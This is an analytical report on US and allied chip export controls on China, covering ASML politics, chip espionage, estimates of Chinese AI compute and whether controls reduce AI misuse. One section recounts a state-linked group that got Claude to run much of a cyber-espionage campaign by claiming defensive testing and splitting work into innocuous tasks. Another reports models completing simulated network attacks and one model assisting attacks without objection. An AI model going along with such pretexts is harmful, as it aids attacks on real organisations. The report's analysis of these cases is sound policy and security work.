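The Dutch government objects mainly on the principle that each country sets its own export rules. In mid-November, Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, quoted a foreign ministry spokesperson: "Extraterritorial measures run counter to this principle and are unacceptable between partners." A week later, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that his government was working to stop the bill.

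ASML could be breaking Chinese law if it obeyed an American order to stop maintaining a machine in Shanghai. IO+ reports that China adopted decrees in 2026 under which foreign companies can face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. Critics in the Netherlands also note that Washington has let Nvidia keep selling advanced chips to China while asking ASML to give up sales.

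### Why these controls take years to work

A ban on selling chipmaking tools takes longer to affect AI developers than a ban on selling chips, which affects the buyer's next data centre. A factory has to install and adjust a new machine, then run silicon through hundreds of steps over several months, before a developer gets any chips to train with. A tool ban also affects only the chips that the unsold tools would have made, because machines already in the factory keep working, often for decades.

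Buyers can also stock up before tighter controls take effect. Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+, while American politicians were openly discussing tighter limits. A long deadline for the allies would give these manufacturers another chance to stockpile. Under the June text of the MATCH Act, the government could extend the deadline only if it reported what it had done to prevent stockpiling.

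The 2019 decision on EUV shows how long the delay can be. It made little difference at first, because SMIC was not yet making chips that needed EUV. By late 2025, TSMC was producing 2-nanometre chips with EUV, while SMIC was still using DUV machines to make 7-nanometre and slightly more advanced chips. Restrictions on servicing should work faster than restrictions on sales, because they affect machines that are already making chips.

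Tool controls can do little about misuse in the next year or two. They may matter more than chip controls in the long run, if they keep China from making its own replacements for the chips it can no longer buy.

### Do the controls speed up China's own toolmaking?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that restricting sales only makes China develop competing machines faster. He has an interest in saying so, but his argument is plausible. A Chinese factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to try a worse local machine, so the local toolmaker never gets the practice it needs to improve. A ban gives that toolmaker guaranteed customers. IO+ also cites critics who think Chinese companies could take apart and copy the machines they have if maintenance ends.

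John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argues the opposite, that Beijing will use imported machines to build up its own industry and push ASML out anyway. China was already trying to build up that industry before the current controls. It set up a large state fund for chips in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in key technologies a national goal in 2015. But these earlier efforts don't show how much faster the work has gone since the bans.

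The results so far are mixed. In April 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that China still had no domestic immersion machine fit for mass production. The best candidate, from the Shanghai company SMEE, had not been confirmed in factory use. But in December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a working prototype of an EUV machine with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype could generate EUV light but had not produced a usable chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for the first one.

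If both reports are right, the controls may have increased China's effort without yet leading to a replacement. A government that wants to slow China for five years could reasonably accept that result, but it looks worse for one that wants to slow China for twenty.

### Do the controls cause spying on chip companies?

A company that cannot buy a machine has more to gain from stealing the plans for it, so there is clear reason to expect tool controls to increase espionage. Some security researchers have made this connection.

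In July 2025 the email security firm Proofpoint published *Phish and Chips*, a study of attacks on Taiwan's chip industry between March and June of that year. It described three hacking groups that it considered to be backed by the Chinese state:

- UNK_FistBump wrote to recruiters and personnel departments at companies that design, make and package chips. The hackers posed as graduate students looking for work and attached files that installed spying software.
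- UNK_DropPitch posed as an investment firm and wrote to analysts at banks and investment firms who follow Taiwanese chip companies.
- UNK_SparkyCarp used a fake login page to collect passwords at one chip company. It had already tried the same company in November 2024.

Reuters, which spoke to Proofpoint, put the number of targeted organisations at about 15 to 20.

Proofpoint inferred the motive from the choice of targets. It reasoned that China wants to make its own chips, that American and Taiwanese export controls make this more urgent, and that the attacks probably reflect that priority. This is sensible, but Proofpoint had no record of the hackers' instructions. The attacks on financial analysts fit this explanation less well, because analysts know a lot about prices, orders and plans but very little about how to build a restricted machine.

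In the best-known recent case of theft from TSMC, Taiwanese prosecutors in August 2025 charged a former engineer and two people who had still been working there with stealing details of its 2-nanometre process. The former engineer had moved to Tokyo Electron, the Japanese toolmaker, and prosecutors said he wanted the information to help it win orders for etching machines from TSMC. They later charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary as well. The charges don't allege any link to a Chinese buyer, and Japan is not under American chip controls, so this seems to have been ordinary commercial theft.

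Two cases at ASML fit the theory better. The company disclosed in February 2023 that a former employee in China had taken data about its technology, and the Dutch newspaper *NRC* later reported that he had gone to work for Huawei. In July 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a Russian engineer to three years in prison for passing information from ASML and the Dutch chipmaker NXP to Russia, which is under heavy sanctions.

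But people were stealing chip secrets long before October 2022:

| When | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| early 2000s | TSMC | TSMC sued SMIC in 2003 for stealing trade secrets. A California jury found against SMIC in 2009, and SMIC settled. |
| mid-2010s | ASML | Former employees took lithography software to XTAL, a start-up with Chinese funding. A jury found against XTAL in 2018. |
| 2015–16 | Micron | Engineers took memory designs to UMC in Taiwan, which was working with China's Fujian Jinhua. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020; an American judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024. |
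| 2017–20 | NXP | Hackers linked to China stayed in its network for more than two years, according to *NRC*. |
| 2018–19 | at least seven Taiwanese chip companies | Hackers sought chip designs and source code, according to the Taiwanese security firm CyCraft. |

ASML rejected the description of the XTAL case as Chinese state espionage, so not every entry is an example of government spying.

October 2022 is also an imprecise starting date because some restrictions came earlier. The United States put Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List in 2018 and Huawei in 2019, the same year the Dutch blocked the EUV sale. Western governments had kept some of the newest chipmaking equipment from China even before that. The hacks of 2018 and 2019 could therefore have been a response to restrictions, though the intrusion at NXP began before the Fujian Jinhua listing.

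The Micron case is more telling because Jinhua could still buy American tools at the time. It lacked the knowledge to compete in the memory business, which Micron had no intention of selling. Companies have a reason to steal such knowledge even without export controls, so the early cases show that the controls are not the only cause of spying. The controls may still have made spying more frequent or changed what spies look for.

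A rise in public cases since 2022 could come partly from more spying and partly from changes in how cases are prosecuted and disclosed, so counting cases would not show how much spying has increased. Taiwan toughened its law on the theft of key technologies in 2022, and prosecutors used it in the TSMC case. ASML said the 2023 theft might have broken export control rules, which gave it another reason to disclose a theft it might once have handled quietly.

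Someone who steals a model's weights can use them straight away, but someone who steals the plans for a lithography machine still needs mirrors, lasers and thousands of other parts that few companies can make, along with people who know how to put them together. That may be why the Shenzhen laboratory hired former ASML engineers. Smaller secrets, such as the settings for an etching step, can also help a chipmaker, but only after it has changed its production line and made new chips.

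## How much computing power still gets through

Export controls can affect misuse and theft only by changing who has compute. Chinese companies can buy foreign chips legally, buy smuggled ones, rent chips abroad, or buy chips made in China. The fullest public count, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, puts their total at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 14% of the world's AI compute. ChinaTalk is confident in this estimate only to within a factor of ten.

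A chip's H100 equivalent is its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by the H100's, so comparing chips this way is much the same as comparing their TPP. A B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s and an H20 as 0.15. Like TPP, this measure undervalues the H20 for inference. It also overstates Chinese chips if they perform worse in practice than on paper.

### Legal purchases

ChinaTalk used company filings and Epoch AI's sales data to estimate China's legal purchases of foreign chips at 460,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. About 63,000 of these date from before the October 2022 controls. Nearly all the rest came from chips that Nvidia and AMD had designed to stay just inside the rules, including almost 1.5 million H20s. The rules therefore allowed most of this compute to reach China without a licence.

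When the US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of unsold stock, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025). The US allowed sales again in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

The January 2026 rule on the H200 could have let in far more. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that it would permit up to a million chips, or about a million H100 equivalents. According to Spheron, about ten Chinese companies got through the first licensing round, each with a limit of 75,000 chips, and only two of them appeared in delivery reports in August. Even if both had received their full allowance, the total would be 150,000 chips. Spheron also relays a Financial Times report that Beijing wants most of the chips kept in Hong Kong to protect chipmakers on the mainland.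 Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a related worry in China that Washington could cut off the supply again at any time.

80,000 Hours reports that Chinese companies have also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI work this year. These cards are made for gaming and design and fall just under the limits. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 has about 0.3 times the computing power of an H100, so a million cards could match 300,000 H100s, though they would be awkward to use for a large training run.

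### Smuggling

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024. CNAS considered these data patchy and probably unreliable, so it combined them with press reports in a simulation. The median estimate was 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from under 20,000 to nearly 800,000.

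Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates in two ways how much computing power had been smuggled by the end of 2025. The first method starts from cases that prosecutors and journalists have reported, discounts them for allegations that may be false, and scales up the result to account for undetected smuggling. Its median estimate is 530,000 H100 equivalents. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each handles, and gives 700,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smugglers moved nearly three quarters of the total in 2025. ChinaTalk's estimate is lower, at 452,000, partly because it assumes that fewer of the chips were Nvidia's newer and faster models.

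Epoch AI's case-based estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that becomes known. Epoch assumes this share is about 25%, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up about 90% of the compute in its list of allegations.

In the Supermicro case, US prosecutors allege that employees of the American server maker sent $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company that was passing them on to China. In the indictment, they specifically allege that $510 million worth arrived, and more generally that most of the front company's servers went there. No court had tested these claims when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. Based on news of the case alone, ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100 equivalents.

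Trade statistics also suggest that a large amount of computing power still reaches China. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, although two countries' trade figures often disagree for other reasons.

C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, counted only chips named in documents, so its total is much smaller than 660,000. In six months of procurement records, it found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips. Even so, 56 chips would be enough to run a very large open-weight model if they were H100s or better.

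Both main estimates stop at the end of 2025, and smuggling along some routes had probably begun to fall by then. Malaysia started requiring permits to export AI chips in July 2025, and 80,000 Hours reports that China's server imports from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. Smugglers may have moved some of that trade to other countries.

### Megaspeed and the resignation at Nvidia

Megaspeed is a data centre company in Singapore. Bloomberg, quoted by Epoch AI, reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors at the company's sites.

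The other 50,000 allegedly went to China. The inventory gap doesn't prove it, since the chips could have been in storage or awaiting installation, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none were diverted. C4ADS traced Megaspeed's owners and concluded that they "may have ties" to China, which is also well short of proof.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026. Days earlier he had admitted to a relationship with a former director of Megaspeed, according to the Romanian news report *CEO-ul Nvidia, Jensen Huang, demisionează după 33 de ani la conducerea companiei*, published by Gândul. The report adds that American intelligence agencies suspect her of collecting information for Beijing. 80,000 Hours, citing The New York Times, says officials also thought she might have been recruited to push for the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China.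 Nobody has publicly established that these suspicions are true.

Jensen Huang's resignation is weak evidence for the spying allegation, because Nvidia gave no reason for it (Root.cz, *Jensen Huang po skandálu s čínskou podnikatelkou odchází z čela společnosti Nvidia*) and the press had also reported that he had a relationship with a subordinate. Beebom's *NVIDIA President Jensen Huang Resigns, Board Names Interim CEO* (2026) reports that Nvidia's board had opened an independent investigation on 8 November and said it had no reason to believe that company secrets or national security had been compromised. ITPro's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* reports that a House committee had asked Huang for a closed-door briefing, and that he promised to cooperate with the company's investigation.

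None of this changes the smuggling estimates, which researchers made months earlier from other evidence. But CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* says the resignation heightened concern about Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia, and the government announced its rule on rented compute four days later.

### Renting abroad

Chinese companies could rent chips abroad openly for most of this period, though lawyers now dispute whether some of the largest deals were legal. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips have about as much computing power as 34,000 H100s, or 45 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. The Carnegie Endowment also reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in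 Southeast Asia for five to seven years.

ChinaTalk estimated a range for each known or suspected project of this kind, added them up, and applied a multiplier for undiscovered deals. The total was about 1.03 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest source of uncertainty was a cluster that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies could in principle have rented at most about 9 million H100 equivalents. That is what remains of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 after subtracting those that went to China, to companies that don't rent out chips, and to the leading American developers. Reported deals add up to about 670,000, and King thinks the number actually rented is probably close to that.

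Chinese companies seem able to use chips rented abroad for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but during training the chips mainly exchange data with others in the same building, so their distance from China matters little. In 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. The Carnegie Endowment says Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia.

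If BIS enforces the November rule and grants few licences, rented compute could fall sharply after February 2027, when the deadline for existing providers passes.

### Chips made in China

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had supplied AI chips equivalent to 904,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei made more than three quarters of that total. The chip counts come largely from company reports and are fairly good, but it's less clear how much useful work each chip does.

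Many of these chips are only partly Chinese. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that Huawei got about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside packaged chips, from TSMC through another Chinese company. The Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's count would have needed only about 1.9 million dies, at one for each Ascend 910B and two for each 910C. So TSMC could in theory have made the processors for every Huawei AI chip sold by then. Much of the chips' memory came from South Korea.

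Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, which equals 23 million H100s. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Half of the total will use a slower kind of memory, and most of the others will use Korean memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before the December 2024 controls. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

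IFP had expected a million H200s to be four times what China could make for itself in 2026, which implies Chinese production of about 250,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone is more than three times that. Part of the difference may come from whether the estimates count chips that depend on foreign parts.

### Adding up the four channels

The table gives H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. All ranges are 90% ranges except King's, whose low ends count only reported deals and whose high ends count everything available for rent.

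| Channel | Low | Central | High | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases | 395,000 | 460,000 | 570,000 | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggling | 194,000 | 452,000 | 1.35 million | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggling | 290,000 | 660,000 | 1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Renting abroad | 600,000 | 1.03 million | 1.8 million | ChinaTalk |
| Renting abroad | 670,000 | near the low end | 9 million | King |
| Chinese-made chips | 560,000 | 904,000 | 1.1 million | ChinaTalk |
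| All four | 1.8 million | 2.8 million | 4.8 million | ChinaTalk |

Renting limits estimates of total computing power more than any other channel, because it leaves much less evidence than smuggling. ChinaTalk's figures for the two are about equally uncertain, each with a range at least twice as wide as the one for Chinese-made chips. But researchers can check smuggling estimates against indictments, customs data and dealers' listings. When ChinaTalk asked the four main American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, none would say.

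ChinaTalk's range for the total runs roughly from the sum of the four low figures to the sum of the four high ones. The four estimates are unlikely to all be too high or all be too low, so if the individual ranges are right, the range for the total is probably too wide.

A second ChinaTalk article, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, started from what Chinese companies use AI for and also arrived at 2.8 million. It estimated that they need at least 558,000 H100 equivalents for training and inference, then assumed that only 20% of the chips China has bought are working at any moment. Assuming 30% would give 1.9 million, and assuming 10% would give 5.6 million, so the agreement between the two articles is not very strong evidence for the 2.8 million figure.

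### Does the United States have 16 times as much?

80,000 Hours says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, but does not say when or what it counts. Other comparisons give very different ratios:

| What is compared | Period | US advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned by five large US companies and by all Chinese companies | end of 2025 | about 14 times |
| Chips that ended up in each country, including Chinese-made ones | since 2022 | about 7 times |
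| Chips that Chinese companies can use, against all others in the world | end of 2025 | about 6 times |
| New compute produced in one year, with no exports or smuggling | 2026 | 21 to 49 times |

The ownership figures come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which gives the five American companies over 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies just over 5%. It left out rented and smuggled chips, though Epoch AI (2026) added smuggled chips to its data on 30 April. Counting smuggled chips, at the central estimate of 660,000, would lower the ratio between the two shares from 14 to about 9. The ratio of 7 comes from Epoch AI's customs and production data, the ratio of 6 from ChinaTalk's totals, and the estimate for new production from IFP.

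A ratio of 16 is therefore plausible for chips that American and Chinese companies own, if it excludes smuggled and rented chips. It is too high for the compute that Chinese companies can use, which matters more for misuse. But Chinese-made chips are harder to use than their speed suggests, so the real gap is somewhat wider than 6 or 7. These ratios go out of date quickly, because the amount of new AI compute sold worldwide doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

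### Are Chinese developers short of chips?

A writer who visited several leading Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot, came away convinced that they were short of computing power. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. That roughly fits the other figures of about 1.7 million H100 equivalents for OpenAI at the end of 2025 and about 1.8 million for China without rented chips. Moonshot's suspension of new subscriptions in July also suggests a shortage, though poor planning may have been the main cause.

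The shortage seems worst for training. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. A company can have plenty of chips for inference and still lack good ones for training. This may also be why developers complain that they need more chips while ChinaTalk assumes that four fifths of China's chips are idle at any moment.

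Others argue that the shortage has made Chinese companies stronger. In May 2025 Huang called the controls a failure that had given local companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster, according to SHINE's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*. He wanted to sell more chips in China, and he was talking mainly about rival chipmakers.

Some evidence suggests that AI companies have learned to use fewer chips. *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%* describes a system that lets many models share the same processors. Alibaba had been using 17.7% of its chips to answer 1.35% of requests, because most of its models were rarely in demand. If the 82% saving applies only to those chips, it frees about 15% of the total. Any cloud company would want that saving, with or without export controls. Epoch AI thinks scarcity gives Chinese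 developers a strong reason to get more out of Huawei's chips, but notes that they still choose Nvidia's when they can get them.

### Differences between companies

The national total is a poor guide to how much compute a particular company has lost. Tencent could rent the equivalent of 34,000 H100s in one deal, and ByteDance has clusters in Malaysia and Norway. A start-up with less money and fewer foreign contacts may have to rely on Huawei's chips or on whatever it can rent in China. The controls may not have affected a hacking group that needs only one server.

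An evaluator who treats every Chinese company as equally restricted since October 2022 will therefore misjudge many of them. Suppose a study finds that attacks linked to one company did not change after the controls began. The controls may have had no effect on the company's behaviour, or it may have rented the chips it could no longer buy. Researchers could not tell which, because China's total computing power is uncertain by a factor of more than two and few companies disclose their own.

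## Does less computing power mean less misuse?

Someone who wants to do harm with AI can train a model, download an open-weight one, or use one that its developer hosts. Chip controls make training much harder, but they do little to stop anyone from running a downloaded model on one server, and they don't restrict the users of hosted models. They may still reduce misuse indirectly, by delaying new open-weight models.

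### Training a model

The arithmetic needed to train a language model is roughly:

training operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

"Parameter" is another word for a weight. A token is a short piece of text, on average a little less than a word. A model's active parameters are those it uses to process any one token, and in many large models they are only a small fraction of the total.

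Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If it runs at 30% of that speed in practice, one chip would take about 960 years to train the model. The November 2026 rule lets a foreign data centre rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence, and 757 chips would take about 15 months.

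Chip controls are therefore a real obstacle to a state agency that wants to train its own large model, perhaps on secret data about other countries' networks. But China's biggest companies can still get enough chips for a training run of this size, and an agency may be able to use the companies' chips.

Most attackers have no reason to train a model from scratch. They can fine-tune an open-weight model, which means training it a little further on examples of what they want it to do. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens takes 3 × 10^18 operations, about a three-millionth of the original training run.

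### Running an open-weight model

Running a finished model takes less arithmetic per token:

inference operations = 2 × active parameters × tokens

The 2 again stands for one multiplication and one addition, here for each active weight. Training takes three times as much computation because the chip must also work out how to correct the weights.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, allows a model up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a long simulated cyberattack. A model with 50 billion active parameters would need 10^19 operations to use all of them, which would take a little over nine hours on one H100 on the same assumptions. This would cost about $18 at Spheron's November prices, adjusted for chip speed. That figure is reasonable, since AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives costs of $1.19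 for DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $46 for GLM-5.2, both Chinese open-weight models.

The attacker also needs enough memory to hold the model. A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs 13 chips. The 757 chips allowed without a licence could hold 58 copies.

These results depend on the assumptions:

- Ten times as many tokens, or ten times as many active parameters, would raise the work to about four days on one chip.
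- Using 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve the time. Storing the weights at 4 bits would cut the memory to seven chips.
- A chip reaches 30% of its top speed only if it handles many tasks at once. One attack on its own might use 3%, which would again mean about four days.
- The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which adds up in long tasks. The 13 chips also leave little memory for the text the model is working on, so an operator would probably use 16.

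Even several of these changes together would not bring a single attack near the threshold. An attacker would need about 1,900 runs of 100 million tokens each to keep 757 H100s busy for a day at 30% of top speed.

The main cost of one attack is renting enough chips to hold the model while it runs. At Spheron's price, fifteen hours on the eight-chip server that can hold Kimi K3 would cost about $810, which is within the $1,000 budget of the weakest attackers on RAND's scale. The threshold also applies only to compute for companies from Macau and the embargoed countries, so it would not affect a criminal gang in Europe however many chips it rented.

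### Using a hosted model

A user of a hosted model needs no AI chips. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

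The attackers chose the targets and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company. They split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude searched networks for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made four to six important decisions in each campaign. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and some of the passwords Claude reported finding did not work.

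Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that other researchers would need to check its claims. But if those claims are true, chip controls could not have prevented the campaign, because Claude ran on computers that Anthropic was entitled to use, and the attackers needed only user accounts and some ordinary hacking software.

Criminals may also mostly use hosted models. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, says most documented criminal use of AI has involved models hosted by companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. One example is a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment and romance fraud. However, this evidence is skewed, because a company that hosts a model can see and report customers' misuse, while nobody may ever notice a model running on a criminal's own server.

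The developer's safeguards are the main limit on this kind of misuse. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model refuses 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. However, OpenAI can block an attacker's account after repeated attempts.

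Chip controls could still affect which models attackers choose. GTG-1002 presumably used Claude because it was better than anything the group could download. Using Claude gave Anthropic the chance to notice the campaign, ban the accounts and warn the victims. A spy who can download an equally good model has no reason to risk being caught this way.

### What more inference does for an attacker

AISI tests AI models' hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model tries to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

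*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a March 2026 paper by AISI researchers, compared how models performed with different token budgets. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Using a newer model made a bigger difference. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, one of the attack scenarios, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8.

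Two months later, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished the whole attack in six of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten. In three of ten attempts, Mythos Preview also completed a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which no model had done before. Its results were still improving with more tokens at the limit of 100 million.

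The newest results are from 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no planted way in. The model had to take administrative control of a company's research network. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. GPT-5.6 Sol did not succeed in any run.

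GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A government could hardly limit chips enough to stop a $168 job without also stopping most ordinary business use.

More inference compute helped models that could already do much of the work, but using newer models helped more. For a single attack, an attacker therefore gains more from a better model than from more chips, and a rule that delays access to better models could do more good than one that limits the attacker's own compute.

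The tests don't show how these models would do against a well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the simulated network or responding to the attack, and a mistake in the router's settings made it easier to reach protected systems. Active defenders might force an attacker to make many more attempts, which would take more compute. But AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better supporting software or a person guiding the model could improve the results.

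### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI has also measured how long it takes open-weight models to match the hacking ability of the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights secret. It gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Zhipu released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

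The gap was wider on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

That range is for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI had tested. On The Last Ones, a test of a long attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models even at release. DeepSeek was therefore more than seven months behind the best models on long attacks. AISI gives these results less weight because it has far fewer tests of long attacks than of short tasks, but long attacks are closer to what a real attacker has to do.

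The open-weight models were also cheaper. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. DeepSeek occasionally refused a task, in which case AISI asked again.

Kimi K3 came out after these tests. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested how well the model could turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 was well behind them but ahead of GLM-5.2, and it helped with attacks without objecting. The gap in scores doesn't translate directly into a lag in months.

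According to Fakti.bg, AISI thinks open-weight models could match the Zero Energy result in 2027. That fits the measured lag of four to seven months, which would run from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026 to between January and April 2027. But AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the sudden improvements that closed models made from April 2026 onwards.

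### The argument from delay

Chinese developers now publish the most capable open-weight models, and they have less compute than their American rivals. If chip controls are part of the reason they are behind, the controls also make criminals everywhere wait longer to download a model as good as today's best closed ones. This is probably the best argument that the controls reduce misuse, because it applies even to people who don't need many chips themselves.

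A delay of months matters most in cybersecurity, because defenders can use a closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good model without safeguards. After the Zero Energy test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to review risk assessments from 2025 or earlier and to fix known flaws within hours. A six-month delay is very useful to a company that follows this advice, but makes little difference to one that takes years to replace its old systems.

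The length of the delay caused by the controls is harder to estimate. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that China's models should be 13 months behind based on computing power alone, but they are about six and a half months behind. It attributes the difference to distillation. The 13 months includes the effect of the whole gap in compute, and export controls are only one reason for that gap. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they would probably have less compute even if they could buy chips freely.

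The narrower gap in AISI's tests doesn't prove that the controls have failed. Chinese companies smuggled and rented many more chips in 2025, so the gap might have stayed wider if governments had enforced the controls better. Better training methods might have narrowed it anyway.

The argument holds only while the best downloadable models come from developers that the controls affect. If an American company released a better downloadable model, the delay would end at once. The argument also applies less well to biological weapons than to cyberattacks. AISI's figures cover only cyber, and a country can't develop and stockpile vaccines in six months as easily as a company can update its software.

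### Harms that need many chips

Chip controls can also limit misuse directly when the misuse requires a lot of inference. The table applies the same assumptions to several uses, with a model that has 50 billion active parameters and H100s running at 30% of their top speed. The numbers of people, messages and cameras are illustrative.

| Use | Assumptions | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| One cyberattack | 100 million tokens over 15 hours | 13, to hold the model |
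| 10 million personalised scam messages in a day | 1,000 tokens each | about 39 |
| 1,000 cyberattacks at the same time | 100 million tokens each over 15 hours | about 620 |
| Reading the messages of a billion people | 10,000 tokens per person per day | about 39,000 |
| Watching 100 million cameras | one picture a second, 250 tokens per picture | about 8.4 million |

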